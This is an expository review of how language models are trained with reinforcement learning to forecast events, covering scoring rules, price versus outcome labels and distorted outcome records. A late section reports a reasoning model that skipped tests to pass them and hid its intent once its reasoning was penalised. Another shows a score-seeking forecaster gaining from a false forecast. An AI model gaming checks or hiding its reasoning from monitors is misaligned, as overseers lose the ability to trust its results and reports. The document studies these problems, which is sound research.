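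They also tested the division while developing AlphaBet, a method for training a model to search for evidence and forecast events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using first the Brier score and then the logarithmic score as the reward, and evaluated 3,188 forecasts from each version. The Brier scores here add the squared errors for all of a question's outcomes, so they range from 0 to 2.

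| Reward | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The model scored 0.731 before any training, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Roughly half of the gap in the first row comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division produced 121 of these, and the other produced three. The second row is cleaner evidence because the two models produced only 10 and 13 unusable answers. Among forecasts that were usable in both versions, the division still made the probabilities significantly worse under both rewards, mainly by making them too extreme. It had no significant effect on how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right.

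### Comparing five proper rules

Even with the division removed, different proper rules can produce different forecasters. The best report is the same under every proper rule, but a model with limited training never quite reaches it, and the rules differ in which errors they penalize most.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B several times on 7,076 resolved questions from the news, with a different scoring rule each time. They left out GRPO's division and the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would also have changed the best report. Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The other two rules, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8), come from a family that lets the developer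 choose the weights in the betting picture. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

The researchers tested each model on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. AUC is the chance that a model gave a higher forecast to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Calibration error | AUC |
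|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | −0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |
| No training | 0.1861 | −0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |

Training with any of the five rules improved on the untrained model. The weakest rule was Beta(8,8), which puts less than a thousandth as much weight on a price of 10% as on a price of 50%. It therefore barely rewarded the model for distinguishing a 5% chance from a 15% chance, although only 28.5% of the test events happened and many must have been unlikely.

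The differences among the other four are small, and each row comes from a single training run. When the researchers trained the Brier and logarithmic versions three times each, the order reversed, and the logarithmic reward had the lower average Brier score, 0.1651 compared with 0.1662. The three Brier-trained models ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gap between the two rewards. The average AUCs were identical, but the logarithmic reward again had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 compared with 0.066.

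The rules differed more clearly in the kinds of error they reduced. Turtel and colleagues used a statistical model to divide each improvement into three parts: bias, a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall; information, how well the forecasts follow what predicts the outcome; and noise, variation unrelated to the outcome. The figures are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, and a negative figure means the error got worse.

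| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

Under every rule, more than half of the estimated improvement came from reducing bias. Outcome training therefore improved the general level of these models' forecasts more than their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Across the three repeated runs, the Brier reward still produced more information than the logarithmic reward, which produced less noise and less bias.

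The comparison used one base model and the same training settings for every rule, so tuning the settings for each rule might change the results. The amount of computation also varied, because the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote answers about seven times as long as the one trained with the spherical score, but its forecasts were worse.

A developer who acts on a single forecast has more reason to want low noise than one who combines several, because combining forecasts can average out some of the noise. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier-trained model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610, and the logarithmic-trained model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

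## Market prices against outcomes in training forecasting models

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for giving its honest prediction of any target, so the developer still has to choose one. For a question on a prediction market, the target can be the market's price on the question date or the eventual outcome.

### A steady price and a noisy outcome

The earlier comparison with outcomes used a crowd that always said 0.60, but market prices also vary from question to question. Suppose a developer has N questions like the one about SpaceX, each with a warranted probability of 0.70. The market's prices for them average 0.62 and vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 0.05. A model that can't tell the questions apart learns the average of its labels. The expected squared distance of that average from 0.70 is

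prices: (0.62 − 0.70)² + 0.05²/N = 0.0064 + 0.0025/N

outcomes: 0.70 × 0.30/N = 0.21/N

The prices' error never falls below 0.0064, the square of the market's bias. The two errors are equal at N = 0.2075/0.0064, or about 32.4, so prices are better labels for up to 32 questions and outcomes are better for 33 or more.

| Similar questions | Error with prices | Error with outcomes | Error with the best mix | Weight on outcomes in the mix |
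|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0089 | 0.2100 | 0.0085 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 0.0210 | 0.0051 | 24% |
| 32 | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | 0.0033 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0021 | 0.0016 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 97% |

A mixed label is w × outcome + (1 − w) × price. If P and O are the errors from training on prices and on outcomes, the best w is P/(P + O), which gives an error of PO/(P + O). At 32 questions, where the two labels are about equally good, mixing them halves the error. But the best weight depends on the market's bias, which nobody can measure without outcomes.

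In general, if the warranted probability is q and market prices have bias b and standard deviation s, outcomes are better than prices once the number of questions, N, exceeds [q(1 − q) − s²]/b². If the market were one percentage point too low instead of eight, outcomes would be better only with more than 2,000 questions.

Some real markets may be about that accurate. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) tested a correction to Polymarket's prices on NBA games just before they began. The researchers fitted a curve that converts each price into how often teams at that price won, then tried it on a season they had left out. The corrected prices had a Brier score of 0.2044, slightly worse than the raw prices' 0.2034. This test can find only errors that depend on the price, such as when teams priced at 60% win less than 60% of the time. The market could still overrate popular teams and underrate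 obscure ones, because those errors would cancel at each price.

The number of similar questions is harder to determine because it depends on what the model has to learn. Lee and colleagues point out that the United States elects a president only once every four years, so a model has few outcomes from which to learn how a particular kind of race will go. It can learn broader lessons, such as how often companies miss their announced deadlines, from thousands of outcomes. Outcomes could therefore be better labels for teaching general forecasting habits, and prices for teaching the details of rare events.

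### Prices from a later date

A developer can also label a December question with the price from February. Lee and colleagues analyze this option with a simple model in which an event, such as a test of the spacecraft, happens between the question date and the resolution.

Suppose the February test has a 75% chance of success, and the launch has an 80% chance after a successful test and a 40% chance after a failed one. The warranted probability in December is then 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70. Traders know the 80% and the 40%, but they put the chance of a successful test at only 55%, so their December price is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.62.

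By late February the test is over, and the traders' mistake about it no longer matters. The price is 0.80 or 0.40, depending on the result. Over many such questions it averages 0.70, the correct probability in December, with a variance of 0.03. The variance of the outcomes is 0.21, seven times as large. If the February prices also have the 0.05 of random variation from the earlier example, they are better labels than the December prices when there are at least five questions, and better than outcomes for any number of questions.

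That last advantage disappears if traders also misjudge what happens after the test. If the February prices are two points too low on average, outcomes are better labels than prices once there are at least 444 questions.

Lee and colleagues simulated this structure under three patterns of forecasting error. They averaged the early prices, the later prices and the outcomes over N imagined cases, and measured how far each average was from the true probability. Early prices were closest when N was small, and outcomes were closest when N was large. The crossover came at a smaller N when forecasters were more biased. Later prices could beat both at moderate values of N, particularly when forecasters were poor at predicting the intermediate event. The researchers chose the error sizes to illustrate these cases, so the simulation does not show where the crossover would fall in any real market. They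 also did not train a model on later prices.

Later prices are also available while a question is still open, so a developer can train on a question about 2028 without waiting until 2028.

### The case for prices

Levy's Oxford thesis makes the main experimental case for price labels. Levy first tested whether a model can learn from random outcomes at all, using school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, in three ways. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model's answer was to the true one. In the second, a weighted coin toss replaced the true answer, so a problem with the answer 40 was labeled 100 with 40% probability and 0 otherwise. In the third, the model was rewarded only for using the right format.

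The model solved about 75% of the problems when trained with true answers as labels, about 67.5% with format rewards alone, and about 65% with coin tosses as labels, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. Levy concludes that the random labels were usually harmful, but the gap between coin tosses and format rewards is only one standard deviation, so it is safer to conclude that 512 random labels did not help.

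This experiment compares training on outcomes with training on perfect labels, and market prices are not perfect. It also uses GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards. The division does little harm when the label is a fixed number, such as a true answer or a price, because it changes the size of the update on each question without changing which answer is best. But with random outcomes, it causes the overconfidence described in the previous section. A model that learns to answer 90 where the right answer is 70 fails the arithmetic test, even if it has learned something about the problem. In a note added in October 2026, Levy writes that the division weakens the thesis's outcome-based results.

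Levy then trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The models read a news summary written by another language model but did not see the current price m. The reward for a forecast p was m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p), which is highest when p equals m. The table shows the average reward before and after training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
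| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no extra training | −0.62 | |

The small models started out scoring below −0.69, the score for answering 50% every time, and ended up well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. Their final scores did not depend on their size. Levy suspects the news summaries limited all of them. In one case, the summary wrongly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had collapsed in a way that met the market's rules, and a trained model answered 100% while the market price was 0.6%.

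Levy also found four summaries in this experiment that revealed the price or a figure close to it. Even if all four belonged to the 128 questions used for the final scores, they could have changed an average by at most 0.16, which is less than the smallest gap between a trained model and Claude.

The more serious limitation is that Levy measured success by agreement with prices. If the true probability were 0.70 and the price 0.62, a model that answered 0.70 would score −0.679, slightly worse than the −0.664 for repeating the price. The small models almost certainly became better forecasters, because prices are good forecasts and the models started far from them. But the experiment can't show whether they would have improved more if trained on outcomes, or whether they improved on questions that nobody trades.

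Levy did train on outcomes in a separate experiment, using resolved questions from Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold. The models could look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before each question's date. They consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to the noise in the outcomes.

Noise may have contributed, but this experiment also used different questions and evidence from the experiment with prices. GRPO's division does not obviously explain the result, since it normally pushes forecasts away from 50%. A model that had learned only how often questions resolved yes would have scored better than one that always answered 50%, unless almost exactly half of the questions resolved yes. These models apparently failed to learn even that frequency, so something in the training setup may have gone wrong.

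### The case for outcomes

Several other experiments have trained models on outcomes successfully. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions and 100,000 more that a language model had generated from news. For each question, the model read headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and the reward was the forecast's negative Brier score.

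The researchers showed the model each question only once, in chronological order, because it memorized the answers when questions were repeated. Their best models were trained with algorithms that omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. They also penalized gibberish, since some of the trained models had started mixing Chinese and English or writing broken sentences.

On 1,265 later questions, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts per question. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Levy had cited an early version of this work as a sign that outcomes were too noisy to train a small model past larger ones, but in the final version, the small model outscored o1. The market price still scored much better, at 0.151, so training closed about 40% of the original gap between the model and the market.

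*Future-as-Label*, by Turtel and colleagues, reported a larger improvement with fewer questions. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model lowered it only to 0.239, so training did more than average out noise. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The researchers did not report how the human forecasters on Metaculus did on the same questions, which makes it hard to judge how good 0.179 is.

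Thinking Machines, which sells a model-training service, published a training recipe, *Forecasting with RL*, that shows about a thousand questions can be enough to train a forecasting model. The recipe uses 1,024 questions from Prophet Arena and leaves out the market prices. Many of the questions concern the same event, such as a win for either team or a tie in one football match, so there are fewer independent outcomes than questions.

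| Experiment | Training questions | Brier score before | After | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 14B model | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | not reported |
| Thinking Machines, Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 0.200 | 0.171 | not reported |
| Thinking Machines, GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 0.205 | 0.153 | not reported |

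Scores are comparable only within a row, because each row uses different test questions. Always predicting the training data's frequency of yes would have scored 0.229 on the Thinking Machines questions, so both models were useful forecasters before this training. About a fifth of GLM-5.3's improvement came from fixing badly formatted answers. Its score also fluctuated during training, and was 0.175 after 16 steps and 0.194 after 48, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

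So few noisy outcomes probably helped so much because the models were mostly learning broad lessons. In the comparison of five scoring rules, more than half of the estimated improvement under every rule came from correcting a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Every question in a training set provides evidence about such a tendency, so N is large even when no two questions concern the same topic.

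### Learning to search

In most of these experiments, the developer chose the evidence in advance and the model learned only to interpret it. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic measured how much this evidence matters. Mantic trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions, using a Brier reward and omitting GRPO's division. The test used a logarithmic score that gives 0 for answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight.

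Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 when it had Mantic's research reports and tools for building a probability distribution, putting it marginally above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The gain is equivalent to raising the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to actual outcomes from about 65% to about 69%. Without the reports and tools, training added only 3 points, and the model never reached 38.6, the score the untrained model had with them.

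In Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet, the model does its own research during training by searching a dated news archive. It forecasts the same event on several dates before the event resolves, and the outcome determines the reward for each forecast. On 230 test events, training lowered GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, on the same 0-to-2 scale as before. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624, and spreading the probability evenly over the answers would score 0.771.

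Much of this came from forecasting each event on several dates. A version trained on the same 1,028 events with only one date each scored 0.668. The extra dates gave the model practice with different amounts of evidence, and the benefit was greatest for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event closed. They did not add independent outcomes, since all the forecasts of an event share one result.

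The researchers also measured the effects of search and judgment separately by giving one model the articles another had found. Articles found by the trained model improved other models' Brier scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's score was better by about 0.06. So although the training included search, the model mainly learned to turn evidence into probabilities.

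Afifi and colleagues had less success with a similar approach. They trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions, hiding market prices and limiting searches to pages from before each question's cutoff. The model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it learned to search less often. On 265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, which they present as a win over Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.256. A difference of 0.002 on so few questions is weak evidence that it forecasts better, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model.

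The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those with prices between 10% and 90%. But the market scored 0.189 on them, so useful information was available. Both models apparently lost more from overconfidence than they gained from the information they found.

### Questions without a market

Another advantage of outcomes over prices is that they exist for events nobody trades. *OpenForecaster* describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 52,000 questions that language models wrote from news articles, such as who would be the next prime minister of Ukraine. The project avoided prediction markets as its main source for several reasons. People write market questions by hand, so there are too few of them. Many have yes-or-no answers, which a model can get right for the wrong reasons. The topics are also unbalanced. In Prophet Arena, 81% of the questions are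 about sports, so a model trained on them could learn rules of thumb about sports rather than how to forecast.

The trained model was competitive with models more than ten times its size on 302 questions from later news. But when Ye and colleagues applied the same training method to GLM-4.5-Air and let it run its own searches, its Brier score worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark and improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. After training, it made 8.3 searches and other tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Ye and colleagues think it searched too little because its training had always supplied the articles.

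### Targets between a price and an outcome

If there are many similar past cases, a developer can reduce the noise in outcomes without a market by using the frequency of success in those cases as the label. This frequency varies much less than a single outcome.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, applied this to American football. They trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through a game, and rewarded it for matching how often teams had won from similar positions in the past. Rewarding it on the actual result of each game had failed, partly because the noisy updates corrupted its written reasoning. When they used past win rates and prevented training from altering the reasoning, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market.

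A simple table of past results reached the same Brier score as this language model, so the model had apparently learned little beyond what the table contained. This follows from the method, because past win rates can teach a model only about the features that define a "similar position", perhaps the score and the time left, and not about an injury a minute ago. Singh and colleagues attribute the market's small remaining advantage to live information of this sort. The method also requires a long record of comparable cases, which is available for football but not for most political questions.

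Other targets combine the price with the outcome. According to Lee and colleagues, Halawi and colleagues (2024) accepted a forecast as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the outcome was yes, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. *Future-as-Label* describes the same work as generating several forecasts for each question, using the outcomes to select those with good Brier scores, and training the model to imitate them. The two descriptions are compatible, since any forecast between the price and the outcome has a better Brier score than the price.

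A band like this prevents a single outcome from pulling the model all the way to 0 or 1, but it makes the model slightly overconfident even when the market price is exactly right. Suppose the correct price is 0.70 and the accepted forecasts are spread evenly over the band. They average 0.775 when the answer is yes and 0.625 when it is no. Since yes happens 70% of the time, the model learns an average of 0.73. A weighted average of price and outcome does not have this problem, because both average 0.70.

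Lee and colleagues suggest another combination, in which the outcome determines the main reward and a penalty discourages forecasts far from the market price. The developer can reduce the penalty for markets with few participants, whose prices are less reliable.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares prices with outcomes as labels while keeping the model, questions and amount of computation the same. Levy's thesis comes closest, but its two experiments used different questions and evidence, and GRPO's division put outcomes at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues ran careful comparisons of forecast dates and of the division, but used only outcomes as labels.

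A fair test would be relatively easy to set up, because resolved market questions have both a price and an outcome. The developer would train one model on each, leave out the division in both runs, and score both models on the outcomes of later questions. Some of those questions should come from outside prediction markets. Heavily traded questions attract a lot of published commentary, so a model trained on them might learn to find and repeat other people's forecasts, which would help little on a question nobody has written about.

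The algebra implies that prices would work better in short training runs and outcomes in long ones. If so, a developer could start with prices and switch to outcomes once the model's forecasts are close to the prices.

### How AI forecasters compare with markets and experts

On their own, the trained models have not outperformed the markets. The table gives Brier scores from three studies that compared a trained model with a market or human benchmark on the same questions.

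In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used another language model's grades as the training signal for reinforcement learning, rather than prices or outcomes. The grader scored each stage of the model's research and reasoning without seeing the outcome.

| Study | Test questions | Trained model | Market or human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
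| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 1,265 | 0.190 | 0.151 |
| Afifi and colleagues (2026) | 265 | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| Chai and colleagues (2026) | 126 | 0.147 | 0.134 |

Chai and colleagues' model came closest, and it beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.205. However, its 126 questions all came from a single week, so the gap of 0.013 could easily be larger or smaller on other questions. Most of the model's improvement came before reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 0.221, a better system for keeping notes lowered this to 0.193, and imitating good examples lowered it to 0.162.

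AlphaBet's model was further behind, trailing the crowd by 0.399 on the logarithmic score. This means it typically gave the actual outcome about two thirds of the probability the crowd did.

A model less accurate than the market can still add information, as AIA Forecaster did. Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet by their 14-billion-parameter model on each of the 1,265 questions, paying an extra cent per share for fees. The bets cost $433 and made a $52 profit. Nearly all of the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where the bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. On questions priced close to 0% or 100%, the model did no better than chance. The simulation assumes that a new buyer could get the last quoted price, which is not always true in thin markets.

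The best AI systems forecast about as well as professional forecasters. Mantic reports that its system beat most professionals and the combined forecast of all participants in the Metaculus Cup in the fall of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest described earlier, the gap between the ten best bots and the professionals was small enough to be due to chance.

These results are little help in deciding whether to train models on prices or outcomes, because Mantic's system had not been trained specifically for forecasting at the time. When the company described its work in March 2026, the most successful systems in tournaments still combined general-purpose models with extensive research.

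Training may help such systems mainly by adding forecasts with different errors. Mantic's best combination of five forecasts had two from its outcome-trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic appears to have chosen this combination using the test questions, which would inflate its measured performance. Still, removing the trained model reduced performance more than removing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, whose forecasts were so similar that one could largely replace the other.

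## Where recorded outcomes mislead

A developer who trains a model on outcomes assumes that the record of what happened is correct and that it measures what they want to know. When both are true, outcome labels can correct an error that every expert shares, but otherwise they introduce a shared error of their own.

### Knee pain and X-rays

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and the gap is nearly as wide among patients with the same grade. Either the extra pain comes from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the scale misses some of the damage.

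In 2021, researchers from Stanford, Harvard and other institutions trained a model on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict how much pain the patient reported in that knee, instead of the grade a radiologist would give. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Black patients in this group reported pain that was, on average, 10.6 points worse on a standard scale than other patients reported. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same prediction from the model.

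| Gap in pain by | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

Asking more radiologists would not have removed this difference, because they all use the same scale. Within racial groups, the model also predicted pain better than the grades did, so it had not simply learned to recognize a patient's race. But it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it relied on. They also did not test whether surgery would help the patients whose damage the grades did not capture.

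### Health costs in place of health

Obermeyer, who worked on the knee study, had earlier examined a case in which an accurate outcome label did harm. American health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a program of extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital.

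The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score that triggered automatic selection for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients had $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because they had more trouble getting care or less trust in doctors. A proper scoring rule would not have exposed this difference in health, because the cost forecasts were well calibrated.

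The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

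All three labels looked reasonable, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions corrected only a small part of the bias.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined health and cost, while keeping the same data and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The number of conditions is also a proxy, since people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore checked measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar, and again found that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

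### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge must release a defendant before the court can learn whether that person will return for trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this example to describe data in which people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. A judge releases the 60 who seem reliable in person and jails the other 40. If released, 10% of the first group and 50% of the second would miss their court dates. Every recorded outcome comes from the first group, so a model that sees only the court records learns a risk of 10%, no matter how much data from this judge it is trained on. If the court then released all 100 based on that estimate, 26 would miss their court dates.

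In a study of New York City bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who handled similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100 and strict judges release 80. The model chooses the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 to jail, and the researcher counts how many of the other 80 missed court. All 80 were actually released, so their outcomes are known, and the researcher can compare the count with the one for the strict judges' 80. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could reduce missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. However, this comparison can't test a model that would release people whom every judge jails.

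*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using decisions on which experts consistently agree to fill in some missing outcomes. This replaces the missing outcome with a consensus label, so it works only if the experts are right in those cases. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) discusses newer statistical methods for handling missing outcomes, which their developers tried out in criminal justice.

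In forecasting, the questions that have already resolved can be a biased sample. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions, each asking whether an event will happen by the end of 2030, and 300 of the events will happen, spread evenly over five years. After one year, 60 questions have resolved, all of them yes, because a question can't resolve no until the deadline. A model trained on these 60 questions would learn that such events always happen. The developer can avoid this by training only on questions whose deadlines have passed.

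### Forecasts that change the event

Some forecasts influence their own outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a patient's medical condition early enough to prevent it.

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call forecasts performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. For example, the property site Zillow's price predictions directly affect what homes sell for, according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022).

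Suppose 60% of a group of patients would develop an infection without treatment, and doctors treat more of them when the forecast is higher, so a forecast of p leads to an infection rate of 0.60 − 0.5p. If a model correctly predicts 60% for untreated patients, the recorded rate will be 30%. After retraining on that result, the model predicts 30%, doctors treat fewer patients, and the rate rises to 45%. The next forecasts are 45% and 37.5%, and they settle at 40%, where the forecast matches the rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability and prove when retraining will reach it. In this simple case, retraining reaches it if a one-point change in the forecast moves the infection rate by less than one point. Even then, a doctor who withholds treatment because the forecast is 40% will underestimate the risk without treatment, which is 60%.

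Influence also undermines proper scoring rules. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that the theory behind them largely assumes that a forecast has no effect on the outcome. Suppose a confident public forecast helps SpaceX keep engineers on the project, so that the probability of success is q(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. The accurate forecast is 0.70, because it makes itself true. The expected Brier loss is

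q(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − q(p))p²

Setting the derivative to zero gives p − q(p) = q′(p)(p − ½), where q′(p) is the forecast's influence. The best forecast is therefore about 0.77, although the true probability is then only 0.71. Exaggerating improves the expected score because it pushes the event closer to certainty, where a good score is easier to get.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) analyzes this incentive and shows that, for yes-or-no questions, a suitable rule can bring the best report as close as desired to an accurate one if the influence is limited. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this. In the betting picture, one such rule for yes-or-no questions gives price t a weight of e^(kt), which shrinks the gap between p and q(p) to q′(p)/k. With k = 20, the gap in the example falls from about 0.05 to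 0.01, but a price of 0.90 gets almost nine million times the weight of a price of 0.10, so a model would learn almost nothing about unlikely events.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes can also reward false forecasts when those forecasts guide a choice. Suppose a hospital asks for the chance of recovery under two treatments and picks the better one. The honest answers are 50% for the first and 5% for the second, with expected Brier losses of 0.25 and 0.0475. A forecaster who cares only about the score should claim that the first treatment has a 1% chance. The hospital then picks the second, and the false claim is never tested. Occasionally choosing a treatment at random would expose it, but some patients would get the worse treatment. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes making several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. A predictable result is then equally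 easy for all of them to forecast, so none gains by steering the hospital toward the treatment that produces it.

These incentives are mostly absent when a developer trains on past events, because the model's forecast can't change an outcome that has already happened. They return if the developer publishes a model's forecasts and then trains it on the outcomes that follow. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) did not evaluate such a loop, and *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the problems that still need methods.

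### Passing the check without doing the task

A program can pass its tests without working. If a developer tests a sorting program on three lists, the program can pass by recognizing those lists and printing stored answers.

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model learned two such shortcuts during training. It ended programs early so that some tests never ran, and it triggered an error that made the testing software skip tests. Both shortcuts worked on many tasks.

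Tricks that fool the checker are more dangerous than the checker's random mistakes. As with the rule that rewarded short answers, every successful trick pushes the model in the same direction, so a larger batch of tasks does not cancel the error. GRPO can also amplify a rare trick. If one attempt in 32 passes by cheating and the rest fail honestly, the cheating attempt gets the same reward as the lone correct solution in Levy's example, 5.6 standard deviations above average.

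A developer can check whether a model is cheating on its tests by keeping some tests out of training. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, the model is probably cheating. Reading the model's reasoning also helps, and Baker and colleagues found that another language model could do this well. But when they also penalized the model being trained for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

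### How forecasting questions resolve

No test suite can check the outcome of an election or a ceasefire, so someone has to read the reports and decide whether the event meets the question's terms. Many Polymarket rules name a consensus of credible reporting as the deciding source, which means the recorded outcome still depends on agreement among people.

The answer to the SpaceX question depends on which spacecraft counts. Lee and colleagues also word the question as completing an orbital flight around the Earth. Their resolution date, 14 March 2024, was the day of the third test flight of SpaceX's Starship, which reached space but did not complete an orbit and broke up on its way down. SpaceX's Dragon capsules had been returning from orbit for years by then. The answer is yes if a Dragon counts, but if only Starship counts, the March flight does not justify a yes under either wording. A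 forecast of 0.70 has a Brier loss of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no.

Some developers use a language model to decide how each question resolved. *Future-as-Label* used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which looked up what had happened without being given the forecasts. Its weights stayed fixed, and the researchers discarded questions that it could not resolve with high confidence.

The resolver's decision is still a judgment, but it differs from a consensus forecast in two ways. First, the resolver has evidence that did not exist when the forecaster answered. Ten experts may agree in December about whether a rocket will launch in March because they have read the same report, but in March reporters can see whether it does. Turtel and colleagues contrast this with having a language model grade a forecast using only the information the forecaster had, which can pass on the grader's biases.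 Second, the resolver doesn't see the forecast, so the model can't raise its score with a persuasive explanation or flattery.

Later reports can share errors too, for instance if every newspaper repeats one false press release. If the errors follow a pattern that the model can predict, the model will learn them. Suppose a certain kind of local event happens 40% of the time, but newspapers report only half of these events, and the resolver counts unreported events as not having happened. The model will learn to predict 20%. Turtel and colleagues argue that resolution errors add noise without giving the model anything to exploit, which is too optimistic when the errors are predictable.

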